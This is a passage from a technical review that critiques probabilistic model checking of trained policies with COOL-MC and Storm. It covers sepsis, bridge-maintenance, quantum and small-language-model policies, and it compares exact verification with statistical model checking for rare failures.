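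In another experiment, each player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The full MDP was manageable with up to 23 players, while COOL-MC handled more than 100. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the chain for 100 players had only 100 states and 100 transitions. With one transition per state, nothing in the chain is random, and the players take their turns in a circle. The experiment shows that the method benefits when trained policies behave very predictably, but it provides little evidence of how well the method would work with 100 players in a harder game.

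A result for tic-tac-toe shows how easily a formula can miss its purpose. Gross reports that the second player always marks three cells of the middle row in a specific order, left, right, centre. The formula is

((left empty U left marked) U right marked) U centre marked,

and its probability is 1. However, the inner parts only require that the left and right cells get their marks at some point, possibly after the centre. The formula is also true of a game in which the player marks the cells in the opposite order. So the result shows that the player fills the row, but not in which order. The formula isn't strictly PCTL either, because PCTL doesn't allow one "until" directly inside another.

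### Sepsis treatment and bridge maintenance

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the method to a medical benchmark. Its MDP has 717 states and comes from about 17,000 records of intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The 25 actions combine five dose levels of fluids with five of drugs that raise blood pressure. Storm calculated from the full MDP that the best policy would keep 87.51 per cent of patients alive and the worst 63.3 per cent.

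The trained network also achieved 87.51 per cent. This was expected because its training began by imitating the optimal policy that Storm had computed. In the second phase, a shield replaced every non-optimal action with an optimal one. The chain had as many states as the MDP, but 35,045 transitions instead of 112,821. Verification therefore confirmed that the training had worked, but Storm could already solve this model without the network.

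Further queries showed that about 21.6 per cent of patients survive without ever entering a state in which the policy gives any treatment. Gross also disabled the network's inputs one at a time, recalculated the survival probability, and found that the network depends mainly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. A second method ranked this input as the most important in 93.4 per cent of the states. A policy that mostly continues the previous dose might do badly with patients whose past treatment is a weaker indicator of their condition, and its perfect score does not show this.

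Gross contrasts these exact probabilities with earlier work that estimated the value of a treatment policy statistically from patient records, but the transition probabilities in the MDP are also estimates from patient records. The 716 clinical states and 25 treatments form 17,900 combinations, more than there are patients, although each patient contributes several time steps. A single number from Storm doesn't reflect the statistical uncertainty in these estimates. An interval MDP could at least carry it through to the result. The records also date from 2001 to 2012, and Gross repeats the designers' warning that nobody should base medical decisions on the benchmark.

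In March 2026, Gross used COOL-MC on a policy for maintaining three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition between 0 (failed) and 9 (excellent), and every four years the policy receives a new budget for repairs and replacements. The probability that a bridge fails was 0.0355. The chain had 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, compared with 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions in the MDP.

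Storm also solved the full MDP and computed a minimum failure probability of 0, so on this model the model checker alone would have produced a safer policy than training did. Gross argues for training on the grounds that full MDPs soon become too large as the number of bridges grows. This is plausible, but a model with three bridges can't demonstrate it. He also invented some of the transition probabilities, so the 3.55 per cent doesn't measure the risk of failure for real bridges.

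Comparisons between two versions of the policy depend less on such numbers. When Gross reduced the policy's input for the first bridge's condition from ten levels to three, the failure probability stayed at about 0.035, so the policy doesn't need precise inspections of that bridge, at least in this model.

### Quantum policies

Measuring a quantum circuit gives a random result, so on real hardware an engineer would have to run a quantum policy many times to estimate the probability of each action. Gross instead calculates these probabilities from a mathematical description of the circuit, including any noise, and uses them to build the chain. This works only for circuits small enough for an ordinary computer to simulate.

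For comparison, he trained a classical network on each task for the same number of rounds.

| Task and query | Quantum policy | Classical policy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | 0.621 (84 s) | 0.7 (4 s) |
| Frozen lake: reaches the goal | 0.03 (6 s) | 0.04 (0.2 s) |
| Frozen lake: follows the top edge and then falls in | 0.124 (1.2 s) | 0.061 (0.05 s) |
| Ski: reaches the goal | 0.437 (0.5 s) | 0.45 (0.03 s) |

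The classical policies did better on every query. Each pair of chains had the same number of states and transitions, since both kinds of policy give every action some probability. Both policies did poorly on the frozen lake, missing the goal at least 96 per cent of the time. By comparison, the network that Gross and colleagues trained on a frozen lake in 2022 fell into the water with probability 0.18. Gross says that he wasn't trying to train good policies, which is reasonable for a test of the verifier, but it means the comparison is weak evidence about quantum policies in general.

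Noise usually made the quantum policies worse. The exception was the Ski task, where a low level of one kind of noise raised the quantum policy's result to 27 per cent above the classical policy's. The chain for this task has only seven states, and a policy that reaches its goal less than half the time can easily improve by chance.

Gross calls the model exact if the policy was trained under the same noise that the model assumes, and an idealised approximation if it was trained on physical hardware. But a safety guarantee depends more on the noise of the device that will run the policy than on the noise during training. If that device is noisier than the model assumes, the calculated probability is wrong for it, even if the policy was trained under the assumed noise.

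## Testing the argument for probabilistic model checking

Gross and Spieker don't set out a full argument for choosing probabilistic model checking over the six works they list. The advantages they claim and the limits they admit suggest the following one:

1. The requirement limits the probability of an event over a whole run.
2. The method only asks the network for its output in each state, so the network's size and type don't matter.
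3. A finite and accurate model of the environment exists.
4. The part of the model that the policy can reach fits in memory.
5. The policy is memoryless.

If all five statements are true, a model checker can calculate the required probability exactly. Solvers, reachability analysis and certificates would show only whether a failure is possible, and merging states would give only a range for that probability.

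### When a yes or no is enough

Some requirements, such as "never go forward close to the edge", concern single decisions rather than limiting a probability. An SMT solver can check this requirement for infinitely many positions. On the discrete track, a model checker would cover only position 3.

For other systems, a yes-or-no answer about whether failure is possible is useless. In the sepsis benchmark, some patients die under every treatment policy, so a tool that only looks for possible failures would reject every policy, including the best one. Gross also calculated from the full MDP that no policy can bring the probability of severe organ dysfunction below 0.44, or that of low blood pressure below 0.53.

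An exact number isn't always necessary either. It helps when a range includes the limit, or when an engineer wants to compare two policies whose ranges overlap.

### Language models as policies

Gross and Spieker's experiments support the claim that network size doesn't matter, at least for small networks. The method took about 0.03 seconds per state for their Crazy Climber policy, which had 1,024 neurons, and about 0.08 seconds for their Avoidance policy, which had 64. One objection is that a much larger network would take longer to evaluate, and the method has to evaluate it for every state.

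Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, tested the argument by using language models as policies. For each state, their program writes a prompt that describes the task and the state and asks for the name of an action. A parser turns the reply into an action, or uses a default action if the reply isn't valid. The program then builds the chain from these actions, as COOL-MC does.

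They tested five open models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, all small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The table gives the probability of failure, the number of states in the chain and the total time. The last row is for a conventional network trained by reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Frozen lake: falls into the water | Stock market: goes bankrupt |
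|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6 states, 34 s) | 0.98 (17 states, 15,276 s) | no answer after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11 states, 13 s) | 0.97 (17 states, 13 s) | 0.15 (691 states, 678 s) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11 states, 21 s) | 0.96 (17 states, 14 s) | 0 (94 states, 133 s) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11 states, 7 s) | 0.96 (17 states, 3 s) | 0 (48 states, 10 s) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11 states, 5 s) | 0 (4 states, 0.5 s) | 0 (48 states, 8 s) |
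| Trained network | 0 (252 states, 5 s) | 0.18 (14 states, under 1 s) | 0 (130 states, under 1 s) |

The smallest model was the slowest, averaging 15 minutes per state on the frozen lake, probably because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The time per answer therefore matters more than the number of parameters. A chain with a million states would take 12 days at one second per state, roughly Llama's speed on the stock market, and 28 years at 15 minutes per state.

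Mistral's perfect score on the frozen lake is misleading. The lake is a 4×4 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, so any route to the goal passes through at least seven cells. Mistral's chain has only four states, so it never reaches the goal. A policy that always chooses "up" would produce this chain, because the agent would slide back and forth along the top row forever. The other four language models fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98, and an agent that picked its moves at random would fall in with probability 0.986.

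The zeros in the taxi task are also weak evidence of good driving. The prompt mentions the petrol station but no passengers, and two of DeepSeek's six replies weren't valid actions. These results show that a safety query needs a second query to check whether the policy achieves anything.

The claim that the method only has to query the policy holds fully only for policies that directly output an action or a probability for each action. A language model normally picks each word at random from a distribution. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same reply, and their result holds only for that seed. An exact result for the model as people normally use it would need the probability of each action. If the reply is a single word, the model's word probabilities give this, although Ollama, the software they used, didn't provide access to them. If the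 model reasons first, the probability of an action is a sum over every possible text that leads to it, and there are far too many to add up.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) addresses a different problem, in which the Markov chain describes the generated text and there is no separate environment.

### Models estimated from data

Exact transition probabilities exist for board games and other systems with known rules. For most physical systems, someone has to estimate them.

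Suppose an engineer watches the robot near the drop move back 1,000 times and sees 100 slips. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the true slip probability p lies between about 0.08 and 0.12. The probability of a fall within four steps is

p² + (1 − p)p² + (1 − p)p³ = 2p² − p⁴,

which is between 0.013 and 0.029 for these values, so the robot meets its limit of 0.05. If the engineer had seen only 50 moves and 5 slips, p could lie anywhere between about 0.03 and 0.22. The probability of a fall would then be between 0.002 and 0.094, and the question would stay open. Interval MDPs extend this analysis to models with many uncertain probabilities.

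The guarantee is now statistical, because an unlucky sample can produce a range that doesn't contain the true value. In a larger model, all the ranges have to be right. The sepsis MDP has 112,821 transitions, so an engineer using the simplest correction would have to be 99.99996 per cent confident in each range to be 95 per cent confident in all of them. The ranges would become very wide, especially with only about 17,000 patients.

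Estimates can also be wrong if the data merge different states. Suppose the robot's records don't distinguish positions 2 and 3, and the robot is at 2 ten times as often as at 3. The estimated probability of falling from the merged state in one step is then about 0.009. In the resulting model, the probability of a fall within four steps is 0.021, which is nearly right for a robot that starts at 2 (0.0199) but far too low for one that starts at 3 (0.109). Letting an imagined opponent pick the position gives a valid upper bound, whereas averaging over the data doesn't give a bound in either direction. Each of the 716 clinical states in the sepsis model is a cluster of similar patient conditions, and Gross acknowledges that the clustering loses clinical detail.

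Marzari and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to the policy in one environment, or to a whole set of environments. An engineer with little data can defend only the last kind of guarantee, which gives a range instead of an exact number.

### Memory, and the reason for training a network

COOL-MC failed on a laptop with 8 GB of memory when the chain reached about three million states. Building only the part of the model that the policy reaches helps if the policy avoids most of the model, but stochastic policies often reach all of it.

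If the full MDP fits in memory, Storm can calculate an optimal policy itself, so training a network and then verifying it needs a justification. Gross's justification for sepsis is that Storm's policy is a table of actions for numbered states, while the network takes 47 measurements as input and may generalise to patients outside the model. That is a good reason to train a network, but the verification only queries the network at the average measurements of each cluster. A real patient's measurements differ from the average, and the network might choose another treatment. The verification therefore shows nothing about the patients for whom the network is supposed to be better than the table.

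Bound propagation, a tool for checking single decisions, could close part of this gap. An engineer could use it to check that the network chooses the same treatment throughout a box of measurements around each average. The calculated survival probability would then cover the network's behaviour in all these boxes, if the transition probabilities also hold there.

### Policies with memory

If a policy observes the complete state of an MDP, memory doesn't help when the goal is only to reach or avoid certain states in a run of unlimited length, because some memoryless policy is always optimal. Memory becomes useful when the policy can't observe the complete state. If the robot couldn't tell position 2 from position 3, it would help to remember whether it had just slipped.

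Engineers often use recurrent neural networks for such tasks. These networks pass a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The next action depends on the hidden state as well as the current observation, so the states of the chain have to include both.

Gross suggests adding the relevant history to the state. This works if a little history is enough. The sepsis model has 717 states, so there are about 514,000 combinations of the last two states and 264 billion of the last four, although a policy would reach only some of them.

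Another option is to replace the hidden state with a small number of memory values. Marzari and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Steven Carr, Nils Jansen and Ufuk Topcu that does this by turning a recurrent network into a finite-state controller. With k memory values, the chain is at most k times as large as without memory. Keeping k small is difficult. Even splitting the range of each of 64 hidden numbers in half would give about 10¹⁹ combinations. Marzari and colleagues add that such abstractions usually include hidden states that no real history can produce, which leads to spurious counterexamples.

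As with a decision tree extracted from a network, the result applies only to the extracted controller, so the engineer would have to deploy that controller instead of the network.

For short runs, a program can also keep the exact hidden state. The robot's moves have at most two outcomes, so there are at most 16 different histories after four steps, but there could be about a million after 20. Language models that act over many steps usually have this problem too, because their prompt contains the conversation so far. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb avoided it by starting a new prompt in every state.

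### Sampling runs instead of building the chain

The list of alternatives in the original argument leaves out statistical model checking, which estimates the probability from simulated runs. The program simulates n independent runs and counts how many satisfy the property. If p̂ is this share and p the true probability, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

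To keep this chance below δ, it is enough that

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, so n must be at least ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. The required number of runs doesn't depend on how many states the model has. For the robot, an error of at most 0.02 would be small enough, because the estimate would be close to 0.02 and the limit is 0.05. That bound requires 4,612 runs.

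The program needs to store only the current run, so it can handle models far too large for an exact calculation. *STMC* (Roohi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports results for systems with up to 10¹⁴ states. The paper's tool spreads its random numbers more evenly than independent draws would, which can cut the number of runs by a factor of more than three on average.

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to trained networks. Its main example is Racetrack, in which a vehicle has to reach a goal on a grid without hitting a wall, and each attempt to accelerate may fail. The network chooses the acceleration, and a simulator samples the outcome. One purpose was to measure how far a network falls short of the best possible policy.

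MoGym, a 2022 tool, combines this kind of check with training. Gross and colleagues describe it as related to COOL-MC and say the main difference is that COOL-MC supports permissive policies and altered inputs. A more basic difference is that MoGym estimates the probability, whereas COOL-MC calculates it.

Tests with MoGym show that the training reward can be a poor guide to how often a policy reaches its goal. On Racetrack, after the average reward had levelled off, the probability of reaching the goal still ranged from about 20 per cent to nearly 100 across saved versions of the network. The best version reached 97.30 per cent, against an optimum of 99.99. In another task, in which a car crosses a city, the best network scored 86.57 per cent, slightly above the optimum of 86.45. No policy can beat the optimum, but the excess is well within the permitted error of one percentage point, and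 choosing the highest of many estimates favours versions that were lucky in the simulation.

Sampling needs fewer assumptions than an exact calculation. It works for recurrent networks and for language models whose reasoning varies randomly, because the program runs the policy without having to list its possible behaviours. It also doesn't need an explicit list of transitions. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* notes that deep statistical model checking still required an executable formal model. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues call this requirement impractical for most AI benchmarks, and their tool works with any simulator with the standard Gymnasium interface.

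Sampling runs isn't always faster than building the chain, however. With 100 steps per run, 18,445 runs contain 1.8 million decisions, more than the number of queries needed to build a chain with a million states. For a deterministic policy, the program can reuse stored answers, so it never needs more queries than there are reachable states. For a random policy that takes a second per query, 1.8 million decisions would take three weeks on one computer.

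### Rare failures

Sampling works badly when failures are very rare. To estimate a probability of one in a million to within 10 per cent of its value, the program would need about 384 million runs. For a step-limited property, a model checker does the same amount of work however small the probability is.

The model has this advantage because it breaks a rare event into more common ones. If the robot slips with probability 0.001, two slips in a row have a probability of one in a million. About 1.5 million observed moves would be enough to estimate the slip probability to within 5 per cent, and so the probability of two in a row to within about 10 per cent. But this relies on the model's assumption that slips are independent. If a wet patch on the track caused most slips, a second would be much more likely after a first, and the calculated probability could be hundreds of times too low. Watching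 complete runs would eventually reveal this error, which would remain however precisely the probability was calculated from the same model.

Properties without a step limit are also difficult to sample, because each simulation has to stop. With a slip probability of 0.0005, the robot is certain to fall eventually, but this takes eight million steps on average. If the program stopped each run after 1,000 steps, it would record a fall in about one run in 8,000. Gross and Spieker stress that their method has no time limit, which is an advantage over sampling.

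Researchers can steer simulations towards failures and correct the estimate afterwards, but they need some idea of how the failures arise. Marzari and colleagues still list calculating the probability of rare events over long runs as an open problem in the field.

The case for exact model checking is therefore clear when the chain fits in memory, the transition probabilities are well known, and the failures are rare or the run has no time limit. If the allowed failure probability is around 0.05 and the run is short, sampling gives nearly the same information with fewer assumptions. Gross and Spieker don't compare their method with sampling.

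### The missing benchmarks

Nobody has compared the methods on the same policies, though such a comparison would be useful. Marzari and colleagues report that whole-run verification lacks standard benchmarks, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements that extend over time. The annual ARCH competition is a partial exception because it compares reachability tools on shared systems, but its results show whether failures are possible, not how likely they are.

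The cart-pole experiments tested different properties. ProVe measured the share of inputs that lead to a wrong decision. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker tried to prove safety for unlimited time, and MOSAIC bounded the probability of failure over seven steps with faulty actuators. The running times can't be compared, because the networks and time steps also differed. COOL-MC couldn't check any of these versions without first dividing the positions and angles into a finite number of states.

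Gross and Spieker claim that their method scales better with network size than those of Bacci and Parker. They infer this from the fact that it doesn't analyse the weights, not from a direct comparison. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show which method would finish first on a given task, because Gross and Spieker's has to enumerate states that Bacci and Parker's can merge. A fair test would use the same network, environment and limit on the probability of failure for each method, and would report how long each takes to reach a correct verdict, including the time an engineer spends writing the model.
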